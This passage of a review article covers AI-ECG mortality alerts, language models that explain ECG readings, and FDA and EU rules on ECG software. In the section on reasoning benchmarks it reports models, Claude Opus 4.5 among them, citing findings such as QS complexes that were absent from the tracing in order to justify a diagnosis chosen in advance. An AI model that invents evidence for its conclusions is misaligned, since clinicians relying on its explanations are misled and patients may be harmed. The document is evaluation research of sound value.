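Chin Lin thinks the alert worked because the network detects subtle signs that people usually miss. Doctors already give intensive care to obviously critical patients, he argues, so the alert mostly helped those who looked less ill. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, suggested to Merschel that the predictions might matter less than the extra time and testing: "If a group is closely watched and tested, they tend to do better."

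Several of the trial's results support Khera. The network's score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a tally of points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Among higher-risk patients, it correlated mainly with heart rate and the early warning score. Nurses record these measurements, so part of what the network detected was already on the patient's chart. The flag also predicted deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and only about 15 of the 45 deaths averted among flagged patients were cardiac. Better general care would be more likely to produce this pattern than the discovery of hidden heart disease would.

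Lin's explanation also has some support. In relative terms, cardiac deaths fell far more than other deaths, as one would expect if doctors were finding and treating heart problems they would otherwise have missed, though this comparison rests on very few deaths. Topol reports that the effect was similar in all the subgroups, but this doesn't settle Lin's claim that less visibly ill patients benefited most, because the researchers grouped patients by baseline characteristics, not by how ill they looked to a doctor.

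Extra attention does not always save lives. A 2019 study by Bedoya and colleagues, cited in the mortality-alert trial's paper, found that alerts based on an early warning score had minimal impact. In the Taipei trial of weak-heart alerts, doctors sought more cardiology consultations for flagged patients, yet the death rate within 30 days was no lower. That trial followed patients for a shorter time than the mortality-alert trial, and its on-screen alert pointed to one heart problem instead of recommending close attention. Still, the two results are evidence against assuming that any alert will help.

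The two explanations also overlap, because attention helps most when it goes to the patients at highest risk. Under usual care, 23% of flagged patients died, compared with about 2.5% of the others. A doctor with 30 patients cannot watch all of them closely, so a list of the three most likely to die is useful even if every fact behind it is already in their charts. On this view, the network adds no new medical knowledge but sorts patients reliably and immediately.

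Hospitals' next steps would depend on which explanation is right. If the benefit comes from doctors paying more attention, a simple formula based on vital signs might achieve as much as a proprietary network, and the benefit might fade as doctors get used to the messages. If the network detects hidden disease, researchers should find out which diseases, so that the alert can name them. Heat maps have not helped with this so far. In an example from the group's review, the map for a high-risk patient highlighted the QRS complex, and the review concedes that a clinician could not use this to check the prediction.

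### The missing third group

A trial could separate the two explanations by adding a third group of patients. Their doctors would receive the same text message, equally often, but the software would choose whom to flag using age, heart rate and the early warning score instead of the network. If deaths fell as much as with the network's alerts, the network would have added nothing beyond directing doctors' attention to high-risk patients. If they fell less, the ECG must contain useful information that the chart does not.

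Sending alerts about randomly chosen patients would isolate the effect of attention even more cleanly. But it would mean falsely telling doctors that patients were likely to die, and it could fill intensive care beds with people who did not need them.

The vital-signs version would be ethical but very large. If its alerts had half the benefit of the network's, 3.95% of patients would die, compared with 3.6% under the network's alerts. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 46,000 patients in each alert group, almost six times as many as in each group of the original trial.

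The researchers could begin to test Khera's explanation with the data they have. Some flagged patients must have had normal vital signs when the ECG was recorded. If the alerts reduced deaths among them as much as among patients with a fast pulse and low blood pressure, the explanation would look weaker, although the comparison would be only rough because the groups are so small.

### The group's other alerts

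No other trial has tested a mortality alert of this kind. A systematic search in the group's 2025 review found 11 reports of prospective AI-ECG studies. Only two had deaths as the main outcome: the 2024 trial and Hsieh and colleagues' economic analysis of the same patients. In August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* included only one randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main outcome, the same 2024 trial.

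The group has run other randomised trials in which the alert named a problem. In ARISE, which covered 43,234 patients according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the network looked for heart attacks with ST elevation and alerted the cardiologist on duty. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. This comparison involved only 132 emergency patients, because few people who have an ECG are having such a heart attack. The network's alerts were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the older Philips program, which probably made cardiologists more willing to come in at night. The benefit is easy to explain because the alert named a condition with an agreed emergency treatment and went to the person who could give it.

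High potassium in the blood can stop the heart, and an ECG is usually ready before the blood test. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence Identified Dyskalemia Using Electrocardiogram (AIDE)* lists 14,989 emergency patients in the potassium trial. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alerts did not significantly increase treatment for high or low potassium within three hours. About 8% of patients in each group were treated for high potassium.

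Among patients whom the network correctly flagged as having high potassium, however, 69.1% were treated within three hours with the alert, compared with 41.6% without it. The researchers had set a strict threshold to limit false alarms, at which the network found only 52.2% of patients with high potassium and 34.7% of those with low potassium. Doctors would also have learned the potassium level from the blood test, so the alert could save time but would seldom reveal a problem they would otherwise have missed.

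In a smaller trial, the group tested alerts for hidden atrial fibrillation in 520 flagged patients under the care of non-cardiologists. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 47.8% of the alert group and 36.0% of the usual-care group, and prescribed anticoagulants to 23.3% and 12.0%, respectively. The researchers did not count strokes.

All these results come from one group with a financial interest in the technology. The National Defense Medical Center has licensed its ECG algorithm to the computer maker Quanta, and most of the mortality trial's authors may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The researchers have published the training code but not the trained network, so another group could build a similar system but would need their cooperation to test this one. By November 2023, months before the full results appeared in a journal, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan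 were using the system.

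## Language models that explain their ECG readings

The Taiwanese alert warned of a high risk of death without giving a reason, and most of the other networks also return only a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can describe what it finds on the tracing, explain what the findings mean and state a conclusion, so its output looks much more like a cardiologist's report. In 2026 several groups tested whether the reasons in such reports come from the tracing.

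### From tracing to text

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the text and repeats. For such a model to read an ECG, developers have to convert the recording into the same kind of lists.

General models such as ChatGPT usually take in an ECG as a picture. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each into numbers. This works with a photograph of a paper tracing, but fine measurements are hard to recover. On standard paper, 20 ms of extra QRS width is only half a millimetre.

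Other models take in the voltages themselves. One is CardioThink, which Wu, Yuan and colleagues built on an open language model (*Reasoning Before Diagnosis*, 2026). Its signal encoder cuts the recording into short stretches and turns each into 768 numbers. A small network called a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the model processes them together with the question.

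Training uses the same penalty as the Stanford rhythm network, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The Stanford network chose among 12 labels, but a language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary each time it writes one. After "ST elevation in leads II, III and", the next word is nearly always "aVF", the third of the lower-wall leads. A model can predict it from the sentence alone and get the same low penalty as if it had examined lead aVF.

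The main practical difference between a language model and a classifier is that a language model doesn't need a list of answers fixed in advance. A doctor can ask about the rhythm, then the QRS width, then whether a scan seems worthwhile. Some systems only write conclusions. In *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, Oikonomou, Aminorroaya and colleagues (2026) developed ECG-GPT on 2.9 million ECGs to write diagnosis statements from an image of the tracing. On 4.1 million ECGs from seven health settings, its accuracy across 26 labels ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. The AUROCs, 0.80 to 0.95 for rhythms and 0.88 to 0.96 for conduction problems, are more informative, because most patients lack any given abnormality, which inflates accuracy. These results are useful, but ECG-GPT states diagnoses without giving reasons for them.

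### Questions asked one step at a time

Models that explain their readings are harder to score. Developers often use a second language model to compare the explanation with a reference text. Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, point out that this second model never receives the ECG, and that another language model usually wrote the reference text. A fluent explanation of the wrong tracing could therefore score well. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of questions whose answers someone can check on the recording.

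The researchers first built software to supply the answers. A neural network marks the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in each lead, and the software measures them, compares the measurements with textbook limits and follows a decision diagram to one of 17 diagnoses. Three specialists in internal medicine approved the diagrams. The researchers kept only recordings on which the software agreed with the existing label, which left 3,084 cases from PTB-XL, a German public collection, and 3,359 from MIMIC-IV-ECG, an American one. The specialists checked 147 of these cases, and the researchers reviewed the rest under the specialists' supervision.

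Each case opens with a plain question, such as whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block. The model then works through the evidence, one finding at a time, in four steps:

1. Choose the criterion that matters for this diagnosis, such as the QRS duration.
2. Decide whether the finding is present on this ECG.
3. Show where it is, by naming the leads, picking the stretch of the recording or choosing the range that contains the measurement.
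4. Decide whether the diagnosis is now established, excluded or still in need of further findings.

For left bundle branch block, the model may have to go through this loop four times, once each for a wide QRS complex, deep S waves in V1 and V2, upright complexes in the left-sided leads, and a notch in those complexes. A case takes about 11 questions on average. The table gives results for the PTB-XL cases, and the results for the American cases were similar.

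| Model | Type | Opening question right | Every step right | Final decision right when given all the correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | Built for ECGs | 85.9% | 6.4% | 22.6% |
| GEM | Built for ECGs | 84.4% | 4.4% | 67.3% |
| PULSE | Built for ECGs | 81.4% | 3.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 67.7% | 6.3% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 63.7% | 6.8% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 55.7% | 3.1% | 87.2% |
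| Hulu-Med (32B) | Medical | 57.1% | 2.9% | 99.3% |
| Random answers | | 49.7% | 0.2% | 33.7% |

A reader who answers each question correctly 90% of the time would get all 11 questions in a chain right only 31% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore had two physicians, a general practitioner and an internist, work through 73 of the PTB-XL cases for comparison. The physicians completed 56% and 71% of the chains, while ECG-R1 completed 8% on the same cases. On the opening question, ECG-R1 scored 85% and each physician scored 86%, so a test of that question alone would not have shown the gap.

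The scores for each kind of question on those 73 cases show where the models failed.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | ECG-R1 | General practitioner | Internist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 61% | 73% | 90% | 93% |
| Which leads show it? | 68% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Which stretch of the recording shows it? | 53% | 26% | 100% | 99% |
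| Which range contains the measurement? | 36% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Is the diagnosis established? | 67% | 36% | 87% | 92% |

Both models were good at recalling what to look for but poor at finding it. ECG-R1 did no better than guessing on the question about the stretch of recording, which had four options, and neither model was far above chance on measurements, where there were five ranges to choose from. The results were slightly worse when Oh and colleagues removed the options and let the models give times and values in their own words.

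The general models usually reached the right conclusion when they were given the evidence. ECG-R1 did poorly in the last column of the first table because it kept answering that further findings were needed even when it had all of them. When the researchers allowed only yes or no, it was right about 90% of the time. Some of its other low scores may also be due to an unfamiliar style of question.

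Two control experiments tested how much the models relied on the recording. Without an ECG, ECG-R1's accuracy on the opening question fell from 86% to 50%, so it does use the tracing for its overall impression. But the average number of steps it completed, out of four, fell only from 1.79 to 1.51, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 2.08 to 1.88. Substituting an unrelated patient's ECG had a similar effect. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG for a general impression and hardly at all for the detailed evidence. Counting completed steps is somewhat forgiving, because a model can pass the first step from textbook knowledge and the second half the time by guessing, but the scores for locating and measuring waves support the same conclusion.

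The benchmark leaves out noisy recordings, patients with several conditions and borderline values such as a P-to-QRS interval of 205 ms, so the models failed on textbook cases that are easier than those hospitals see. However, the format penalises skipping checks, even though an experienced doctor may legitimately be sure of a diagnosis after one striking finding and never check the rest.

### Checking what the model saw

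Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, let the models explain their readings freely, then scored each explanation on perception and deduction. Perception measures whether the features it describes are on the tracing, and deduction measures whether those features point to the right diagnosis according to medical references.

To score perception, a program built on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 splits the explanation into separate claims, such as "inconsistent RR intervals" (uneven gaps between beats). It then writes code to test each claim against the voltages, using a separate network that marks the waves. To score deduction, the researchers delete the diagnosis from the explanation and use the remaining text to search a database of diagnostic criteria. The score is the share of the closest matches that belong to the patient's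 actual diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues tested the checker on 1,000 ECGs that had notes from cardiologists. It confirmed 83% of the findings in the notes, and every finding in 67% of the notes. When the researchers reversed the descriptions, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow", it fully confirmed only 12% of the notes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the failures blamed the wave-marking network for 63% of them. In 17%, the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

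The models did much worse than the cardiologists. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, yet the checker confirmed all of its claims in only about 15% of explanations. On questions about rhythm and wave shape, OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, two models trained on medical signals, had every claim confirmed in 25% to 30% of explanations. Most other results were below 10%. Most claims could still be true, because an explanation with many claims is less likely to be entirely right. If an explanation makes six claims and each has a 75% chance of being true, all six will be true only 18% of the time. The checker usually confirmed at least half of the claims in 70% to 80% of explanations.

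The models ranked differently on deduction, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first, Claude Opus 4.5 second, and the signal models performing poorly. In one case, OpenTSLM correctly described upside-down T waves but missed that they could mean a thickened left ventricle when combined with tall QRS complexes.

The opposite failure, a correct diagnosis with a false explanation, is more worrying. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from one tracing and cited "deep QS complexes" and deep Q waves as its evidence. A QS complex is a QRS complex made up of a single downward wave, and it can appear when the muscle under a lead has died. It is a textbook sign of a heart attack, but this tracing had no QS complexes.

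A test that scored only the diagnosis would count this answer as correct, but the false reason could harm the patient. Q waves take time to develop and often persist for years, so a doctor who believed the explanation might mistake a new heart attack for an old one and look less urgently for a blocked artery. Another doctor might check the tracing, find no QS complexes, and reject a correct diagnosis.

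Xu and colleagues suspect that the model chooses a diagnosis first and then produces criteria to fit it, partly because its text states the diagnosis before the evidence. Sentence order does not prove how the network reached its answer, but the correlations across models also support this explanation. Accuracy of the final diagnosis correlated strongly with deduction (0.70) and barely with perception (0.18). The correlation with deduction is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores compare the model's output with the same diagnosis. The low correlation with perception means that a model can often be right without describing the tracing correctly.

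### ECG-R1, CardioThink and ECG-LLM

These failures come partly from the training text. Few collections contain explanations written by cardiologists, so developers usually give a language model the diagnosis and ask it to write a plausible justification. A network trained on thousands of these justifications learns to write text that sounds like one.

In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the explanatory text itself. They used software to measure 14 features in every lead, including the P-to-QRS interval, the QRS duration and the height of the ST segment. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then wrote 30,000 explanations from these measurements, following a textbook's fixed order and numerical limits. They trained their model, ECG-R1, on these explanations, then trained it further with rewards for good answers. Part of the reward was the share of the reference explanation's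 key phrases that ECG-R1 included at the matching step. If the reference for one step contains three phrases, such as "QRS 150 ms", and ECG-R1 writes two of them, it earns two-thirds of the reward for that step.

On 2,381 test ECGs, ECG-R1 scored 80.3 out of 100 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 74.7 for GEM (the best earlier model), 31.5 for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 80.6 for tying statements to ECG features, compared with 65.3 for GEM. DeepSeek-V3.1 did the scoring and had also written ECG-R1's training explanations, so its scores may have favoured ECG-R1's style. But four cardiologists who rated 100 cases agreed on the ranking, giving ECG-R1 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, GEM 3.89 and GPT-5.1 2.83.

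These ratings seem inconsistent with ECG-R1's chance-level scores for locating waves in the step-by-step benchmark. They can both be true if ECG-R1 usually gets the overall interpretation right and then writes the sentences that normally accompany it, many of which will be correct for that patient. The measuring software only helped write the training text, so ECG-R1 has to estimate the intervals itself when it reads a new ECG.

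CardioThink has the model write in four stages, covering rhythm, conduction, wave shape and overall impression, before it lists the diagnoses. It had the highest F1 score on all six classification tasks that Wu and colleagues tried. On a task with 23 categories it scored 67.0, against 46.9 for PULSE, the best of the earlier models. The researchers' own comparison on that task suggests that the staged reasoning was not the reason for the higher score.

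| Version of CardioThink | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses only, no written reasoning | 63.2 |
| Free-form reasoning, then diagnoses | 63.3 |
| Reasoning in four stages, then diagnoses | 64.1 |
| Four stages, with further training on rewards | 67.0 |

Writing out the stages added less than one point. The further training added about three points. It rewarded correct diagnoses and the presence of all four sections, but did not check whether the content of those sections was true. Three medical experts scored a tenth of the test explanations, giving them 63 out of 100 for matching the actual abnormalities and 70 for logic, so the reasoning was decent but far from reliable.

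In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) broadened the range of questions a model can be asked by turning ECG measurements, heart ultrasounds, magnetic resonance scans and clinical details from 186,409 patients into more than five million questions and answers. The model reads the voltages and answers questions in ordinary language, including some that normally need a scan. When given no tracing, it requested one instead of giving a diagnosis. On a standard set of yes-or-no questions about PTB-XL recordings, it was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier system. It scored 68.3% against 57.1% when it had to choose between findings, and 38.3% against 41.0% when it had to list every relevant finding.

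Its most striking results come from EchoNext's public test set of 5,442 ECGs. The middle column in the table shows results for a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the output of ECG-LLM's own signal encoder.

| Condition | EchoNext-Mini (F1) | Classifier on the same encoder (F1) | ECG-LLM (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick left ventricular wall | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
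| Weak right ventricle | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Ejection fraction of 45% or less | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The gains for the first two conditions are surprisingly large. ECG-LLM's answers about wall thickness have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.85. EchoNext-Mini, trained for this task, reached 0.73, and the simple classifier on ECG-LLM's encoder reached 0.75. A language model may well extract more from an encoder than a simple classifier does, but it is odd that ECG-LLM gains so much on thick walls, which are hard for other networks to detect, and nothing on weak pumping, which they detect well. Information about the test patients may have leaked into training. An outside hospital should test the model before anyone relies on these figures.

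Newer designs again rely on measuring the waves. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (August 2026) describes a small model that receives the tracing on standard grid paper with the P wave, QRS complex and T wave already marked in colour. The model outperformed others, including ones specialised for ECGs, in both measuring waves and naming diagnoses.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on teaching cases

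Many people will upload a tracing to a general chatbot. *How well do large language models interpret ECGs?* (Kamalanathan, 2026) tested Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and Claude on 70 ECGs from a series of teaching books. Two reviewers, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored each answer from 1 to 7 against the textbook diagnosis. Gemini averaged 6.09, ChatGPT-4o 6.04 and Claude 5.41, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three were weak at identifying the heart's axis and bundle branch blocks.

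Six out of seven looks better than the other results for general models, but textbook cases are chosen because they are clear, and the models may have seen the books or discussions of them during training. *Multimodal large language models demonstrate consistently low accuracy for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), a larger test from the same Sydney hospital presented in August 2026, reported less encouraging results on 599 cases.

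Results like these go out of date quickly. The newest general models in the detailed tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Without any special training in ECGs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 64% on the opening question in the step-by-step benchmark, up from 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings about wrong evidence therefore describe models from late 2025 and early 2026, and the tests are worth repeating on newer ones.

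### How much the written reasons add

Like a cardiologist, and unlike a classifier, a language model can explain why left bundle branch block widens the QRS complex. Because that explanation is true of every patient with the condition, applying it to one patient also requires seeing that this patient's QRS complex is wide. The models mostly got this step wrong. So far, their written reasons connect a diagnosis to physiology much better than they connect the physiology to the tracing.

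Defenders of the models could argue that experienced cardiologists also often recognise a pattern at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. That is probably true, so a reason given after the conclusion can still be useful if it holds up when checked against the tracing. In the step-by-step test, the two physicians could nearly always point to the right lead and the right stretch of the recording when asked, and the models could not.

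Written reasons have a clear advantage over heat maps because a reader can prove them wrong. A doctor can check "the QRS lasts 150 ms" with a ruler in a few seconds, but a coloured patch over the QRS complex contains no definite claim to check. This advantage depends on someone checking. In the experiment on physicians who took advice from a language model, they resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation, and a confident paragraph about QS complexes may have the same effect on a busy doctor.

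Software could do much of the checking. Claude Opus 4.5 described features that were not on the tracing when it read a picture, but it checked findings fairly well once it could run code on the voltages. It confirmed 83% of the cardiologists' findings with its wave-marking tools and 69% without them. A hospital could have a measuring program supply the intervals and let the language model reason from them, much as the old rule-based programs separated measuring from interpreting. The general models scored high when they were given the correct steps, which suggests that this arrangement would work well for them.

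Language models could also use information that a classifier never receives. For the woman who fainted with a QTc of 470 ms, a model could read her medication list and last year's report, identify a new antibiotic and suggest checking her potassium. This would get closer to the cause of her long QT than a label could. The benchmarks described here do not test this, because they cover what the tracing shows but not why the patient has that finding.

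## What regulators allow ECG software to claim

A company that sells ECG software for medical use in the United States may claim only what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. A short official statement, called the indications for use, sets out which patients the software is for, what it reports and what clinicians should not do with the result.

### Five indications compared

The table compares five products. The Apple Watch feature analyses the wearer's pulse, not an ECG, but its claim is similar to the others. Its entry comes from Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use*, and the entry for atrial fibrillation risk comes from Tempus's instructions for its own product. The other three entries come from FDA documents. The text for Anumana's network, which looks for weak pumping, is in FDA (2025), the text for Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic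 cardiomyopathy, is in *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, and the text for EchoNext is in FDA (2026).

| Product | Patients | Output | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch notification | Aged 22 or over, no earlier diagnosis of atrial fibrillation; no prescription needed | A notification of possible atrial fibrillation | "Not a complete diagnosis"; a professional should review it |
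| Tempus ECG-AF | Aged 65 or over, no recorded atrial fibrillation, no pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, no heart surgery in the last 30 days | Increased risk of atrial fibrillation within 12 months, no increased risk, or unclassifiable | Not a diagnosis, and no basis for treatment |
| Anumana low ejection fraction | Adults at risk of heart failure | Ejection fraction of 40% or less detected, not detected, or error | Not a stand-alone diagnostic device |
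| Viz HCM | Aged 18 or over, no pacemaker | A flag for suspected hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | Clinicians should not use it to make or confirm a diagnosis |
| EchoNext | Aged 18 or over, no pacemaker | A flag for structural heart disease, sometimes with flags for six specific forms | Same wording as Viz HCM |

None of these companies may present its result as a diagnosis, or a negative result as proof that the patient is healthy. Tempus adds the most detailed restrictions. A doctor who learns from its test that a patient has an increased risk of atrial fibrillation should consider follow-up, but should not prescribe anticoagulants or implant a heart monitor on that basis, and should not repeat the test within 12 months.

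The products' intended patients differ more than their disclaimers do. Tempus also sells a product that looks for high pressure in the lung arteries, which the FDA cleared in August 2026. It is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness or swelling (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). EchoNext flags high lung pressure too, but its indications include any adult without a pacemaker, even a healthy 25-year-old.

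Publicity does not always follow the official wording. In a NewYork-Presbyterian press release (2026), Pierre Elias says of EchoNext that "we are able to diagnose" high-risk conditions. The FDA's text rules out using it for diagnosis, and the hospital's own clinical article describes it as a triage tool, not an end diagnosis.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as implanted heart valves, usually need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies. Most ECG software is in class II and reaches the market in one of two other ways.

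A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new device type and writes requirements, called special controls, for that device and later ones of the same type. A later company can use the 510(k) route by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA clears such a product but does not approve it, although several announcements about EchoNext use the word "approved".

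Viz HCM went through the De Novo route in 2023 and created a new device type, cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software, which now includes the other ECG networks in the table. Products of this type suggest how likely a disease is so that a clinician can consider further tests. The FDA's definition excludes diagnostic-quality output and the detection of abnormal rhythms. Tempus still got its atrial fibrillation product cleared as this type in 2024, presumably because the product estimates future risk and does not name the rhythm on the tracing. The definition refers to software that identifies a single condition, but the type also includes EchoNext, which has an overall flag and six others.

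The special controls require the company to test its software on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites, and this data must be separate from the training data. The company has to report results by site, demographic group and type of ECG machine. It also has to check that users understand the output, and warn them that the output may not be enough on its own to justify another test.

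Viz.ai's evidence came from stored records of 3,196 patients at three hospitals, all in eastern Massachusetts. The network missed 92 of the 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Its specificity was 99.1%, but the disease is rare. If one person in 500 had it, only 13.7% of the people flagged would have it. When a patient had no imaging and the chart did not mention the disease, the reviewers counted the patient as not having it, so some apparent false alarms may have been undiagnosed cases.

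The FDA accepted the low predictive value because the disease is hard to find and follow-up tests carry little risk. Its reasoning about missed cases is weaker, because it calls them the primary risk but cites high specificity as the safeguard, and specificity measures false alarms. It also accepted a usability test on cardiologists only, arguing that other clinicians would probably be more inclined to refer patients for follow-up. In the EAGLE trial, however, primary care clinicians ordered no scan for half of the patients the Mayo network flagged.

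A 510(k) submission can need even less. When Anumana changed its low-ejection-fraction software in 2025, mainly to make it work with more Philips machines, the FDA cleared the new version on software and labelling checks alone. The FDA also approved a plan that lets Anumana release improved versions without a new application. Each new version must match or beat the previous version's sensitivity and specificity in a multicentre study of past recordings, with at least 20% new data. The plan is a sensible way to keep software current, but it does not involve following any patients.

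EchoNext's submission was much larger, with 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. The company's summary describes the study as retrospective in one place and prospectively enrolled in another. Either way, the study measured how often the software agreed with an ultrasound scan. The FDA took about four months to clear the software, from 2 February to 8 June 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

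These reviews cover accuracy, labelling and software quality. They do not test whether clinicians act on the flags or whether patients live longer, because the law does not require companies in this category to show either. A clearance is therefore very little evidence that the software benefits patients. It is good evidence that somebody tested the software on data from outside hospitals, which has not been done for many published ECG networks.

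### Why software that reads a signal counts as a device

In 2016 the US Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of device law altogether. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a recording system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
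3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

An ECG network fails the first condition because its input is a signal, and adding a heat map or a written explanation would not change that. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, but the exclusion of signals is in the statute, which guidance cannot alter.

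Software that reads "QTc 470 ms" in a woman's notes and warns her doctor about a new antibiotic might therefore escape device regulation, while a program that measures the same interval from her ECG voltages would not. The distinction depends on the type of input, not on how much harm an error could do. It has some logic, since a doctor can check a drug list but not what a network found in 30,000 voltages. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because a product's regulatory status depends on its maker's intended use, and a doctor can upload a tracing even if the maker didn't intend that.

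### Europe and the Queen of Hearts

In the European Union, which has no equivalent of the FDA for these products, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. A company assembles its own evidence, and an independent certification body, called a notified body, reviews it for all but the lowest-risk devices. The company can then put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

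Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb instead if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if that decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Official guidance, for example, assigns class IIb to an app that analyses a heartbeat to guide a physician's diagnosis.

The company must also evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. But the regulation counts a better diagnosis as a clinical benefit in its own right, so a company does not have to show that patients live longer. The public learns less than in the United States, because the regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices.

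The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will add duties for medical software that needs assessment by a notified body, including rules on training data and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. The following month it proposed looser rules for classifying medical software. In late 2026, therefore, the device regulation is the main EU law governing what ECG software can claim.

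Queen of Hearts, a network that looks for blocked coronary arteries, became available first in Europe, where Powerful Medical sells it with a CE mark. In the United States, the FDA gave it a breakthrough designation, which Powerful Medical says brings faster review and closer contact with the agency. The designation is based on a product's promise and does not allow its sale. The FDA authorised Queen of Hearts in September 2026 through the De Novo route, which lets the agency write special controls for heart attack software and lets later products claim equivalence to Queen of Hearts.

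MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical's AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026) summarises the US claim as detecting ST-elevation heart attacks and equivalent patterns. That wording is closer to the guidelines' categories than to the "occlusion" category the developers trained the network on. The difference matters most for patients who have a closed artery but almost no ST elevation. Powerful Medical also plans to build the network into emergency equipment made by corpuls, which crews use in more than 70 countries.

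### EchoNext on OpenEvidence

Hospitals usually buy ECG software and connect it to their own recording systems. But in June 2026, Pathway Labs announced that clinicians would be able to use EchoNext free through OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot. A clinician submits an ECG and receives a prediction. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, 650,000 American physicians use OpenEvidence.

The patients may now differ from those in the FDA study, who all had a scan within 30 days of the ECG because a doctor had ordered one, and 34.8% of whom had structural heart disease. On OpenEvidence, doctors may submit a routine tracing from a healthy office worker or one from a breathless 80-year-old. The table applies the study's sensitivity (73.7%) and specificity (75.2%) to 1,000 people from four groups.

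| Share with structural heart disease | People flagged | Flagged people who have it | Cleared people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 272 | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 297 | 25% | 4% |
| 35% | 419 | 62% | 16% |
| 60% | 541 | 82% | 34% |

The first two rows probably overstate the false alarms, since EchoNext flagged only 9% of people in its silent run. The direction of the change is still clear, and Pathway Labs gave the FDA similar estimates. In its study, 42.2% of people flagged for a leaking valve had one, but the company expects that share to be 16.0% in a group where one person in 20 has the condition.

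The last row shows a different danger, that a doctor who is already worried may submit the ECG in the hope of reassurance. At that level of risk, about a third of the people with a negative EchoNext result would have the disease. The FDA's text forbids using a negative result to rule out further tests, but the software cannot detect why the doctor submitted the ECG.

A hospital could limit these problems by using health records to choose whose ECGs to analyse. *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026) describes a Yale system that does this. On OpenEvidence, each clinician chooses whose ECGs to analyse.

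### Who has to act on a result

The indications leave the next step to the clinician. Anumana's software is for use "jointly with clinician judgment", and patients with a negative result from Tempus's low-ejection-fraction product should still receive ordinary evaluation. None of the indications in the table specifies whether the emergency doctor who ordered the ECG or the patient's own doctor should arrange the scan, which is the question EAGLE's clinicians could not settle.

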